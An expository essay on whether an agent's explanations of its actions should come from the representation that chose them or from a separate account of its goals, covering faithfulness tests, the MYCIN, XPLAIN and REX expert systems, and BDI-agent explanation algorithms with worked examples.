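# Explaining an Agent's Actions: From the Representation That Chose Them or From a Separate Account of Its Goals

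## What it means for an explanation to come from the decision process

An explainable agent is a computer program or robot that chooses its own actions and can answer questions about why it chose them. Designers build such agents for training simulators, games and interactive stories, and programmers use the same methods to debug their agents. A designer can base the answers on the goals, beliefs and plans that produced the action, or on a separate description of the agent's goals, which is not guaranteed to match them.

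This matters, for example, in a virtual firefighting exercise where a computer-controlled firefighter goes into the basement of a burning house to search for a victim. His own program may have chosen the search, or his commander, played by a human trainee, may have ordered it. The two cases look the same on screen, but the trainee needs to know which one is true. If the firefighter went on his own initiative, the commander may not know he is there and may give an order that puts him in danger.

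Both stories fit the man in the basement, so watching the search more closely won't show which is true. That depends on the state of the program when it picked the action, specifically whether the character held a belief about an order and whether that belief affected the choice. In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, Harbers, Broekens and colleagues make a related complaint about Debrief, an early explanation system for simulated players, which inferred what a player must have believed without access to the player's actual beliefs.

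### Two designs

An agent is a program that takes in a situation and selects an action, usually many times. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent works to bring about. The agent's policy is the rule that maps situations to actions. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) write the policy as P(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Today a trained neural network often does this mapping.

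The decision representation is the data and structures inside an agent that cause it to choose one action over another. The firefighter's decision representation is the goals, beliefs and plans that its program stores explicitly. For a robot that runs on a neural network, it is the network's internal numbers, none of which need correspond to anything a person would call a goal. A separate goal representation is a description of the agent's goals that someone keeps or builds to explain its actions. The agent does not use it to choose actions, so deleting it would not change the agent's behaviour. It might be a list of captions that a programmer wrote ("searching a room: looking for victims"), or a model that infers goals from recorded behaviour.

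A designer who uses a shared representation draws explanations from the same representation that the agent uses to choose its actions. These explanations are true to the decision because they refer to what produced it, but they may be impossible for anyone to use. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe the extreme case, where the most reliable explanation of a complex learned model would be a detailed breakdown of its code.

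A designer who explains an agent's actions from a separate representation of its goals can choose words and a length that suit the listener, even when the agent's internals are unreadable. But the explanation may cite reasons the agent never had. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example when a programmer changes a decision rule and forgets to update the description that goes with it.

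In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, a set of slides from 2010, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues made nearly the same distinction. They named "two main streams", explanations derived directly from the agent's behaviour and reasoning, and explanations that need additional information or knowledge. They questioned the quality of the first kind. The only drawback they listed for the second was "more modeling", meaning extra work. They did not list the more serious drawback that the additional knowledge might be false of the agent.

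### True, convincing, justified

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what caused the decision (older texts, going back to the rule-based expert systems, say "fidelity"), and plausible if a listener finds it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's reasoning, whereas a clumsy explanation would at least have made the judge cautious.

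Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that researchers shouldn't measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation seems, because anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject measuring it by whether explanations help users perform better. They imagine a system that claims to highlight the words a model relied on, but actually highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted, and they make better decisions even though the highlights don't show what the model relied on.

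Claims that a design guarantees faithful explanations also deserve suspicion. Researchers treated attention weights, the numbers some language models use to weight the words of their input, as a built-in explanation of the output until later work cast doubt on this. The same caution applies when the explanation and the decision share a representation, because mistakes can enter when the system selects information from that representation or when it puts the selection into words.

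Justifying a decision is different from explaining it. "Someone could have been trapped down there" justifies the basement search by showing that it was a good idea, whether or not the firefighter's program represented that possibility. If he went only because of the order, the sentence is a sound justification but a false explanation. The difference matters most for bad decisions, because a faithful explanation of one will often sound foolish. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a method must be able to explain a model's errors as well as its successes, and they warn against grading explanations by human-written correct answers, because those record what the model should have done.

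A faithful explanation doesn't have to be complete, either. Even a small action has many causes, and nobody wants to hear them all. Davies and Esfandiari, in a 2026 paper on contrastive explanation, point out that people tend to ask contrastive questions ("why did you do this instead of that?") and that a good answer picks a few key factors. In a study by Harbers and colleagues, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy wrote 88 explanations of what virtual characters had done in a shipboard fire exercise. Sixty-two contained a single belief or goal, and the other 26 contained two.

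Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX*, show how to shorten an explanation without making it false. Their system collects the factors behind an action from an execution trace, a time-stamped record of what an agent believed, pursued and did. For example, a cleaning robot might pick up garbage because it believed there was garbage at its location, had the goal of taking it to the bin, and preferred doing that to exploring further. When someone asks why it picked up the garbage instead of exploring, the system drops any factor that would have supported exploring equally well. The shorter answer contains only factors from the original list, so shortening it doesn't introduce anything false.

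An explanation that gives a real cause can still mislead by omitting another. Suppose the firefighter would have searched only if he had an order *and* believed there might be a victim. If he says only "I thought someone was trapped," he omits the order and misleads the commander on the point in question. Jacovi and Goldberg note that any explanation is an approximation and loses information, so they want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree instead of passing or failing a method.

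### Changing the cause and replaying the decision

A claim that an explanation is faithful means little unless some check could refute it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this an explicit condition and gives an example of a method that fails it. If an explanation method gives the same output after someone randomises a network's weights, the method was not explaining that network.

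The usual check is to change the factor that the explanation cites, hold everything else fixed, run the agent's decision again, and see whether the action changes. This check is based on the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 definition of causal dependence, which Mueller (2024) quotes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* before criticising its use. Under that definition, an event E causally depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred.

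A hypothetical delivery robot turns back in the middle of its route and reports that it did so because its battery was low. Its program gives "go on" a fixed score of 5. "Turn back" gets half a point for every percentage point the charge reading is below 30%, plus 8 points if an operator has sent a recall order. The robot chooses the option with the higher score.

Suppose the reading was 18% and there was no recall order. Turning back scored (30 − 18) × 0.5 = 6, which is more than 5, so the robot turned back. A tester restores the robot's state at the moment of decision, changes the reading to 80% and reruns the decision. Turning back now scores 0 and the robot goes on, so the explanation passes. The table lists two more situations in which the robot turns back and gives the same explanation.

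| Situation (invented) | As it happened | Reading set to 80% | Recall order removed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 18%, no recall | 6: turns back | 0: goes on | no order to remove | no order to remove |
| Reading 26%, recall sent | 10: turns back | 8: turns back | 2: goes on | 0: goes on |
| Reading 18%, recall sent | 14: turns back | 8: turns back | 6: turns back | 0: goes on |

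In the second situation, the robot's report is plausible because 26% is fairly low, but it is unfaithful because the robot would have turned round even with a full battery. We would expect such a report from a separate goal representation that happens to caption turning round as "battery low".

The tester edits the battery *reading* because that is what the program used. If a faulty sensor had shown 18% on a battery that was three-quarters full, "I read my battery as low" would still be a faithful account of the decision, even though "my battery was low" would be false. The tester also has to decide which alternative reading the explanation is about, since a small edit may not change the action. In the first situation, a reading of 19% gives 5.5 points and the robot still turns back. If the policy involves chance, one replay proves little, so the tester has to compare rates. If the robot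 turned back in 92 of 100 unedited replays and in 11 of 100 with the reading set to 80%, the reading mattered a great deal. If it turned back in 90 of the edited replays, the reading hardly mattered.

Testing only the factors an explanation cites cannot reveal a cause it omits. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test that can find such omissions. The tester makes one controlled change to a language model's prompt, then checks whether the decision changed and whether the model's new explanation mentions the change. The explanation counts as faithful if both happen or neither does. If only the decision changes, the explanation has omitted a cause. If this standard were applied to every factor at once, any short explanation would fail, even an honest one, so which omissions count has to depend on what the listener asked.

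This test uses inputs and outputs because its designers could not see the internal computation. Other tests use other proxies for that computation, each with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that their results can differ across tasks and models.

### What a replay can miss

The third row of the table shows the standard problem case, in which either the low reading or the recall order alone would have turned the robot round. The robot still turns back if only one of them is changed, so a tester who changes one factor at a time concludes that neither was a cause. Mueller calls this overdetermination and argues that it leads researchers who study neural networks to miss some causes entirely. Changing both factors together reveals them, but the tester has to think of the right pair, and ten candidate factors make 1,023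 possible combinations. The firefighter may be another example. If he had an order but would have gone into the basement anyway, he still goes there in a replay without the order.

Each event in a causal chain can depend on the one before it without the last depending on the first. In an example Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Mueller expects such cases to be normal inside neural networks. In an explanation of the form "A made me believe B, and B made me do C", each step may therefore be correct even though C did not depend on A.

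Harbers and colleagues point out that two agents with differently arranged goals can act identically yet generate different explanations. Suppose a cooking agent wipes the counter after mixing the batter and before frying. One programmer might make the wiping part of the goal "make the batter", and another might make it part of "fry the pancakes". The two agents may behave the same however the kitchen changes, so a tester has to cancel the frying goal inside each agent to tell them apart. The agent that wipes as part of making the batter will still wipe the counter, and the other won't.

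The same researchers also suggest giving an agent extra background beliefs solely for use in its explanations. The agent always holds these beliefs, so they never affect its observable behavior. But the action depends on them, so a tester who switched one off by hand would block the action and, by the test's own standard, correctly record the belief as a genuine cause.

All of this assumes that a replay reproduces the original decision. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a cause cannot be distinguished from something that happened alongside it by reading a finished transcript, and they ask for replays from a saved state with one thing changed. To test such replays, they saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random and a fixed script, rather than a language model, chose the actions.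 The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the program's position in its stream of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that too, all 24 matched. A tester who had edited a battery reading in one of the faulty copies could have attributed a chance difference to the edit, so they recommend comparing an unedited replay with the live run as a control.

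## The dispute over explanations in expert systems

Researchers first argued over these two designs in the 1970s and 1980s, while building expert systems, programs that give advice by applying the knowledge of human specialists. Most of these programs stored that knowledge as if-then rules that anyone could read, and they could record every rule they used, so it was easy to produce a true account of a decision. People disagreed about whether that account was useful to users, and what to offer them if it wasn't.

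### MYCIN and the rules it had used

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, diagnosed infections and recommended drugs for them. Each of its rules linked a few premises to a conclusion, and MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify the organism causing a case of meningitis, it searched for rules with conclusions about the organism and tried to establish their premises. It used further rules to do this, until it reached a premise that required information from the doctor.

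When MYCIN asked for information, the doctor could type "why". MYCIN took this to mean "why do you want this information?" and printed, in English, the rule that used the information and the goal that the rule served. A doctor who typed "how" after a conclusion saw the rules that had led to it. This was a simple case of a shared representation, because the explainer read the same rules and goals that MYCIN reasoned with.

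*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces part of a MYCIN consultation about a patient called J. Smith. MYCIN's 23rd question was whether Smith was a "compromised host", someone with weak defences against infection. The doctor typed "why" three times before answering no, and each time MYCIN's explanation moved one rule closer to the program's main goal.

| Request | What MYCIN wanted to determine | Rule it printed |
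|---|---|---|
| First "why" | Whether Smith is immunosuppressed | 343: a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed |
| Second "why" | Whether Smith has received corticosteroids | 395: a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids |
| Third "why" | Which organisms are causing the infection | 543: in bacterial meningitis with only circumstantial evidence, corticosteroids are evidence for E. coli (0.4) and two other organisms |

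These answers were faithful. If the doctor had said yes, rule 343 would not have applied, so MYCIN could not have used it to rule out steroids. After the consultation, a user could ask how MYCIN had concluded that Smith had not received steroids, and learn that it had used rule 395 and that the last question before that conclusion was number 23.

But rule 543 doesn't explain to a doctor what steroids have to do with E. coli. Clancey explains that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN didn't store this reason and could apply the rule without it. Another of its rules was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can blacken a child's permanent teeth, but the rule includes neither fact.

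Clancey found that numbers like the 0.4 in this rule reflected both how strongly the evidence pointed to a diagnosis and how important it was to consider that diagnosis when choosing treatment. A doctor could therefore read the rule exactly as MYCIN stored it and still misunderstand it, by taking the 0.4 to measure only how strongly steroids point to E. coli.

MYCIN couldn't explain the order of its questions either. It established that Smith had meningitis before it considered whether the infection was bacterial because whoever wrote rule 543 had put the premises in that order, for a reason they never recorded. In other cases, the order had no medical reason. MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroids because it tried rules in numerical order, and rule 535 came before rule 543 only because someone had typed it in first. That explanation would be useless to a doctor, but any medical reason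 for the order would be false.

Clancey ran into these gaps while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. Students needed to know why the rules were right, so he asked doctors. They often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed, or they gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly hadn't been relying on those reasons. This complicates the complaint that the rules left out the experts' reasoning, because some of the medical reasons may have played no part in the experts' own decisions.

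A chain of rules was still useful to people debugging a program. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, judged edited traces helpful for debugging but of limited value to most users. Southwick, in an overview of explanation systems, noted that designers need to follow a program's deductions to find invalid ones. The next systems addressed a different problem, which was helping a user such as a doctor decide whether to trust a recommendation.

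### XPLAIN writes the program and remembers why

William Swartout found the same gap in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that helped doctors set doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes informal trials in which medical students and fellows ran the program and asked him questions aloud. One asked why the dose should be reduced temporarily. Swartout answered that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis, but the program's own explainer could not have given that reason.

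That explainer translated the program's code into English, so its explanations always matched the code, but they also included the code's bookkeeping. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, the explanation described the program adding myxedema to one list, removing it from another, setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and adding myxedema to the reasons for reduction. It didn't make plain that the program was going to lower the dose. It also couldn't include the reason a lower dose was sensible, because the programmer had used that knowledge to write the code but hadn't recorded it there. Swartout compares this to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

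His solution was XPLAIN, a program that writes the advisor and records how it does so. XPLAIN stores a model of the relevant medical causes and effects. In this model, low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each increase the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over its pacemaking, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. XPLAIN also stores general principles of treatment. Under one of them, the doctor should give less of a drug if the patient has a condition that causes the same dangerous effect as the drug.

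An automatic programmer, which Swartout calls the writer, starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals. When it reaches the goal of anticipating toxicity, it searches the causal model for conditions that fit the principle. It finds low potassium and high calcium and writes code to check for each. The writer saves the whole tree of goals, including the principle behind each step.

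When a doctor asks why the advisor needs the potassium level, the explainer finds the current step in that tree and looks up the principle that put it there. It then explains that low potassium and digitalis both make the same dangerous heart rhythm more likely, so the program lowers the dose when potassium is low. If the doctor next asks about calcium, the explanation is shorter and points out the similarity with potassium. The explainer skips steps that the principles mark as bookkeeping.

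It's less obvious whether these reasons belong to the decision representation. The writer produces the advisor once, and the finished advisor never uses the causal model, so deleting the model would not change the recommended doses. But if someone removed the link between potassium and the heart's rhythm from the model and ran the writer again, the new advisor would have no potassium check. XPLAIN therefore faithfully explains why the program contains a check, as distinct from why the check lowered a particular patient's dose. Testing the first kind of explanation requires editing the causal model and rebuilding the program. Editing the patient's data and replaying the decision tests only the second.

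### Explainable Expert Systems and the demand for fidelity

Swartout, Johanna Moore, Cécile Paris and others extended the idea into a general framework for building expert systems. In the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris says that a system built this way stores facts and definitions, general plans for solving problems, a history of how the program writer combined them, and an execution trace. The explainer can read all of these.

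The team's main example was the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggested improvements to Lisp programs. One suggestion was to replace the command `setq` with `setf`. A conventional expert system would have contained a rule for that replacement, with no reason attached. The program writer instead started from a general plan to improve some quality of a program by applying transformations that enhance that quality. The facts defined a transformation that enhances maintainability as one that replaces a less general command with a more general one.

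The user therefore saw a recommendation with a reason. `setq` can assign a value only to a simple variable, while `setf` can assign one to any "generalized variable". The explainer selected this difference from many because it was the one that mattered for maintainability. It then added a definition of "generalized variable" because its record of what the user knew didn't include the term. Paris concedes that some readers may not think `setf` makes programs easier to maintain, but a user who sees the reason can at least disagree with it.

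Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, drew up nine requirements from this work and from studies of how people explain things. The first, fidelity, requires an explanation to accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. They argue that the explainer has to compose its text from the same knowledge that the system uses to solve problems, because nobody can ensure that text a programmer wrote in advance stays accurate as the system changes.

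An explanation written separately from a program's code can become false when the code changes. The old Digitalis Advisor, for example, reduced the dose when a patient's serum calcium was above 10. Suppose a programmer had written a caption saying so, and a colleague later raised the limit to 10.5 without updating the caption. A doctor with a patient at 10.2 would read that the program had reduced the dose for high calcium when it hadn't. An explanation generated from the code would have included the new limit.

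I find this argument convincing against captions, but it proves less than the requirement claims.

An explanation composed from shared knowledge is guaranteed to use the system's own facts, but those facts may not have produced the decision. Paris lists the claim that replacing `setq` with `setf` enhances maintainability among the facts that the advisor's knowledge base states explicitly. If the program writer used only that entry, the comparison between simple and generalized variables justified the recommendation but didn't cause it. A tester could check this by deleting the facts about variables, rebuilding the advisor and seeing whether it still made the recommendation.

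The explainer's purpose also affects what it includes. In the `setf` example, its goal was to persuade the user to make the replacement, and it chose its material accordingly. An explanation designed to persuade may leave out whatever weakens the case, even when every sentence in it is true of the system.

### REX builds a second argument

Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, treated explanation as a second problem for a computer to solve. They argued that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the original reasoning substantially and add further knowledge. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, compared this to human experts, who remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill the gaps with textbook knowledge and other memories. He suggested that this freedom may be one reason human explanations are so good. The same freedom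 also allows an honest expert to give a reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX, did not change the expert system it explained. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe REX's stages. The expert system supplies clues about its reasoning, and a filter selects which ones to pass on. The next module searches a separate body of knowledge, the "explanation domain", for concepts that justify the clues. A final module puts the result into English. The user sees a connected argument from the data to the conclusion the expert system had already reached.

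A made-up case shows how the two arguments can differ. Suppose an expert system for heating engineers has a rule for diagnosing a failed expansion vessel, the small tank that absorbs the extra volume of hot water. The rule is that the vessel has failed if the boiler is over ten years old and the water pressure rises sharply as it heats up. A householder reports that her boiler is twelve years old, that the pressure rises sharply when the heating comes on, and that it is too low every morning. The system concludes that the vessel has failed.

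The filter passes on the conclusion and both pressure readings, but not the boiler's age. Using its separate knowledge of how heating systems work, the explainer explains that a failed vessel can't absorb the expanding water, so the pressure rises until a safety valve lets some water out. When the system cools, it is short of water and the pressure is too low. This explanation is correct and accounts for everything the householder noticed about the pressure, and she will find it much more useful than the rule.

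If we rerun the diagnosis with normal morning pressure, the expert system still identifies the vessel as the fault, so the explanation included something that wasn't a cause. If we make the boiler only five years old, the rule no longer applies and the system doesn't reach that diagnosis, though the boiler's age wasn't in the explanation. The explanation gives the householder a good argument for the conclusion, but it is unfaithful to how the system reached it.

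The filter determines how tightly the first argument constrains the second. The explanation has to end at the expert system's conclusion and account for any clues the filter lets through, but the explainer fills in the rest by searching for what Wick calls "plausible connections". If the filter had let through the boiler's age, the explainer would have had to account for it, perhaps by saying that the rubber inside a vessel perishes over time. More clues keep the explanation closer to the original reasoning, but they also bring back the clutter that made traces hard to read. If the filter let through only the data and the conclusion, the explainer would produce the same account even if the expert system had reached its conclusion by guessing.

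Wick writes that the explainer could substitute an easier approach if an expert system's strategy is too complicated for a user. He also summarises a 1993 workshop whose participants concluded that, for some users, reconstruction could answer "what if" and "why not" questions without access to the expert system's method. But such answers can be wrong. In the boiler case, a householder who asked "what if my boiler were newer?" would be told that the diagnosis still stood, when the expert system would have withdrawn it.

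Wick distinguishes explanations of how something in the world works from explanations of the steps behind a decision. REX's approach suits the first kind well. It could tell a doctor why steroids make E. coli more likely, which MYCIN could not. Its explanations of the second kind can be trusted only to the extent that its clues show the steps behind the decision.

A reconstructed argument can also help check a conclusion. Wick suggests using one to test rules that an expert system has learned from experience, since trying to justify a rule may turn up exceptions that the learning process missed. If the explainer can't find a route from the data to the conclusion, the conclusion may be wrong. But if the expert system used a bad rule and the explainer finds a good route to the same conclusion, the people who need to fix the rule won't see it in the explanation.

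### What each side still lacked

Enriching the shared source removes the need for a second account only when someone knows the reasons and is willing to write them down. Clancey notes that most of MYCIN's causal rules described medical complications that are hard to express as bodily processes, so there was often no detailed mechanism to add. Enrichment also can't supply a reason for an arbitrary choice, such as the order of MYCIN's rules, and it doesn't help when a program's method is sound but its user can't follow it. Wick accepted that XPLAIN produced excellent explanations but thought they suited the engineers who build such systems better than other users.

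The work involved was another obstacle. In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998), Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues observed that developers had been slow to adopt frameworks such as Explainable Expert Systems, because the extra knowledge was a burden to write and seemed to contribute nothing to the program's main job. Paris and her colleagues' answer was that explicit knowledge also makes a system easier to maintain and extend. They had used the framework for several other systems, including ones that diagnosed faults in a space station and helped doctors prescribe treatment in cardiac intensive care. Few developers seem to have been persuaded, since Lacave and Díez judged in 2004 that most expert systems of the day explained themselves even less well than MYCIN had.

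Barzilay and colleagues criticised REX too, because it had to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning to find its causal chain. They proposed a compromise and built it into the Security Assistant, a program that recommends defences for computer systems. A communication specialist designs a second representation purely for explanation, based on how a human expert explains such recommendations to non-experts. The expert system fills in this representation while it reasons, so the explainer doesn't have to work out afterwards how the data might have led to the conclusion.

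This second representation is separate because it has no role in choosing the defences, but its contents come from the actual run. It is also simpler than the expert system's own representation, which records that a defence in one location prevents a type of damage in certain places, unless certain other damage disables it. The second representation records only that the defence prevents the damage. A user can understand that at once, but won't learn from it what could make the defence fail. The old maintenance problem also remains, though it is smaller, because a programmer who changes a rule must also keep the instructions for filling in the second representation up to date.

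## Explaining actions from the goals and plans an agent executes

MYCIN could print the rule it had used, but it couldn't give the rule's purpose because nobody had stored one. A program that controls a robot or a simulated character often has to store its goals anyway to decide what to do next. If a simulated firefighter walks to the fire truck because his program contains the goal of fetching an explosion meter, an explainer can read that goal from the program, and nobody has to write and update a separate account.

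### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

A BDI agent is a program that explicitly stores beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are its information about the world, such as "there is smoke". Its desires are what programmers usually call goals. Its intentions are the plans it has adopted and is carrying out.

The programmer supplies a library of plans. *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey, 2024) describes these as recipes for achieving goals. Each plan has a context condition, which must hold before the agent can use the plan, and a body of steps. Each step is either an action or a smaller goal with its own plans. A goal-plan tree is a diagram of these goals and plans, with the main goal at the root, the ways of achieving it as branches and the actions as leaves.

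The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs, looks for a plan that serves its goal and whose condition is met, adopts that plan, and carries out the next step. These beliefs, goals and plans already have names that a person can read.

Findings from psychology are another reason to explain actions in these terms. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, draws on Bertram Malle's account of how people explain what they do. Malle identified three types of reason: desires, beliefs and "valuings", which are positive or negative feelings about an action or its outcome. Someone might explain a trip to the pool by saying that she wanted some exercise, thought the pool was open and loves swimming. Later experiments found that people explain robots' behaviour with the same concepts.

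A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent may be able to give explanations that are both faithful and easy to follow, because it chooses its actions using the kinds of reasons that listeners expect to hear. Ordinary BDI agents have beliefs and goals but no valuings, so Winikoff and colleagues added valuings as preferences between options.

Malle's account supports the vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. It concerns the reasons people give, and the doctors Clancey interviewed gave reasons they clearly hadn't relied on.

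### Reading one tree down and up

The designers of the training exercise with the basement search also worked out a program for a firefighter agent. The agent's main goal is to handle the incident, which divides into extinguishing the fire and saving the victim. It can extinguish the fire with water or foam. To use water, it goes to the house and then puts water on the fire. To save the victim, it goes to the house and carries the victim away.

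The program reads this tree downwards to choose an action. The agent senses smoke and the sounds of a fire, and a rule turns these into the belief that there is a fire. That belief activates the goal of putting out the fire. If water is available, the agent adopts the water plan and goes to the house.

The explainer reads the same tree upwards. Suppose there was no water and the agent used foam. Starting from that action, the explainer finds the belief that there was no water, then the goal of extinguishing the fire and the belief that there was a fire, and finally the goal of handling the incident. The trainee can see the fire and knows a firefighter's goals, so the explainer removes those parts and answers, "I used foam because there was no water."

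Going to the house is harder to explain because it appears in two plans. To show which one the agent was following, the explainer moves up the goal tree to the goal both plans share, handling the incident. It then reports why the agent chose one plan over the other. For example, it might report that there was a victim and that saving victims takes priority over fighting fires.

### Winikoff's algorithm

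Early explainers like this one used a few fixed patterns to pick reasons out of the tree. Winikoff and several co-authors replaced the patterns with a general algorithm, which *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extended to contrastive questions.

The algorithm depends on how each goal relates to the branches below it. Some goals require all of their branches, either in sequence or in any order. Others require only one, so the agent chooses among them. In a free choice, the agent can take any branch whose condition holds. In an ordered choice, it tries the branches in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition holds. In an exclusive choice, no two conditions can hold at once.

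Given an action, the tree, and a record of what the agent did and which conditions held, the algorithm collects reasons in four steps:

1. **Desires.** It takes every goal above the action, except those that offer a choice. "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee" and is more informative.
2. **Beliefs that made the action possible.** It takes the preconditions of the action and of everything the agent did before it, leaving out any that an earlier action was bound to bring about. It adds the conditions on the action itself and on the branches above it.
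3. **Beliefs that ruled out alternatives.** At each free choice above the action, it adds the failed condition of every branch that was unavailable. At an ordered choice, it does this only for branches that come before the chosen one. At an exclusive choice it adds nothing, because the chosen branch's condition already rules out the others.
4. **Valuings.** At each free choice, it looks for branches that were available but not taken, and adds that the agent preferred the chosen branch to each of them.

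In the running example, Jo, an academic visiting another university, wants coffee. The kitchen machine makes free but bad coffee and needs a staff card, either Jo's own or one borrowed from a colleague. His colleague Ann has a machine in her office that makes good, free coffee, but he can use it only when she is there. A shop sells the best coffee, but he needs money to buy it.

Suppose Jo has his own card and money, a colleague's card is also available, and Ann is out. He gets his own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

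The goals above that action are getting a staff card, getting kitchen coffee and getting coffee. Getting a staff card and getting coffee both offer a choice, so the algorithm drops them and keeps only the goal of getting kitchen coffee. Having his own card is both the action's precondition and the condition on its branch, so it counts once. The table shows all six reasons and which remain when the question becomes "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?"

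| Reason | Where the algorithm finds it | Kept for "instead of a colleague's"? |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | A goal above the action | No |
| I had my own card | Precondition of the action | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Condition on the kitchen branch | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Failed condition of the office branch | No |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Available branch not taken, at the choice of card | Yes |
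| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Available branch not taken, at the choice of coffee | No |

The contrastive version first finds the lowest point where the branches for the two actions meet, which here is the choice of card. Anything above that point applies equally to both cards, so the algorithm removes it. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, because someone who asks about this action presumably found the earlier ones unsurprising. Jo answers that he had his own card and preferred to use it.

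A contrastive question doesn't always shorten the answer. If someone asks why Jo got his card instead of going to the shop, the branches meet at the choice of coffee, near the top of the tree. Applying the rules to that question keeps all six reasons, including Ann's absence, which is irrelevant to choosing the kitchen over the shop. If the questioner names no alternative, the algorithm combines the answers for every possible alternative, which again gives all six in this example.

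Contrastive explanations shorten the answer more in bigger trees. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes and up to five levels deep, and compared full explanations with contrastive ones. Once the full explanation had more than ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant as the full one grew.

### Preferences, failures and what the wording omits

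When the agent takes one branch while another is available, the algorithm infers a valuing, and the explanation reports that the agent preferred the branch it took. This is correct if the agent compared the branches, but an agent that chose its own card at random would also report preferring it. That explanation would state the agent's desire and beliefs correctly, but the preference would be false. A valuing's faithfulness therefore depends on whether the programmer described the choice correctly in the tree.

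Winikoff and colleagues label each option with its quality, cost and distance so that explanations can refer to these properties. If Jo buys coffee at the shop, the explanation can be that the shop's coffee has the best quality and that quality matters most. It can also include an option's drawbacks, for example that he chose worse coffee because it was cheaper and closer. These labels are part of the decision representation only if the agent uses them to choose. If it selects plans by some other rule, the labels are a separate description stored in the same tree.

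The wording of an explanation can also leave out something that counted against the choice. In one example, quality and price are equally important, and both matter more than distance. Jo goes to the shop, and the explanation is that the shop is better on quality and distance. Both claims are true, but the explanation doesn't mention that the shop is also the most expensive option.

Their version of the algorithm handles two further kinds of reason. The first is a later action that the current one makes possible, as when the agent goes to the kitchen so that it can make coffee there. The second is a failed attempt. If Jo goes to Ann's office for coffee, finds that she has left for a meeting, and goes to the shop instead, his explanation includes that he tried to get coffee from her machine and failed. Without that reason, a listener might think he had wanted shop coffee from the start.

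### Where the firefighter's explanations go wrong

Suppose the firefighter goes to the house to extinguish the fire. When he arrives, he sees a victim and switches to the rescue. If someone then asks why he went to the house, "to extinguish the fire" is correct, but a commander may conclude from it that he still hasn't seen the victim. An explainer that used his current goal would answer "to save the victim", which is not why he went. A good answer has to include both goals and when he switched.

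Another problem is that some of what determines an action may not be stored as a belief, goal or plan. The firefighter should normally save a victim before fighting the fire, but if there is a danger of explosion he should fight the fire first, because an explosion could create many more victims. In 2APL, a programming language for BDI agents, the programmer can express this with three rules. The interpreter, the software that runs the program, tries the rules from top to bottom and uses the first that applies.

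| Position | Correct order | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If explosion danger, extinguish the fire | If fire, extinguish the fire |
| 2 | If victim, save the victim | If victim, save the victim |
| 3 | If fire, extinguish the fire | If explosion danger, extinguish the fire |

If the agent believes there is a victim and a danger of explosion, the correct program fights the fire and the incorrect one starts the rescue. The two programs contain the same rules in a different order. An explainer that reads the beliefs and goals in the incorrect program would report that the agent is saving the victim because there is a victim. This is true, but it hides the mistake, which is that the agent also believed there was a danger of explosion and never reached the rule about it.

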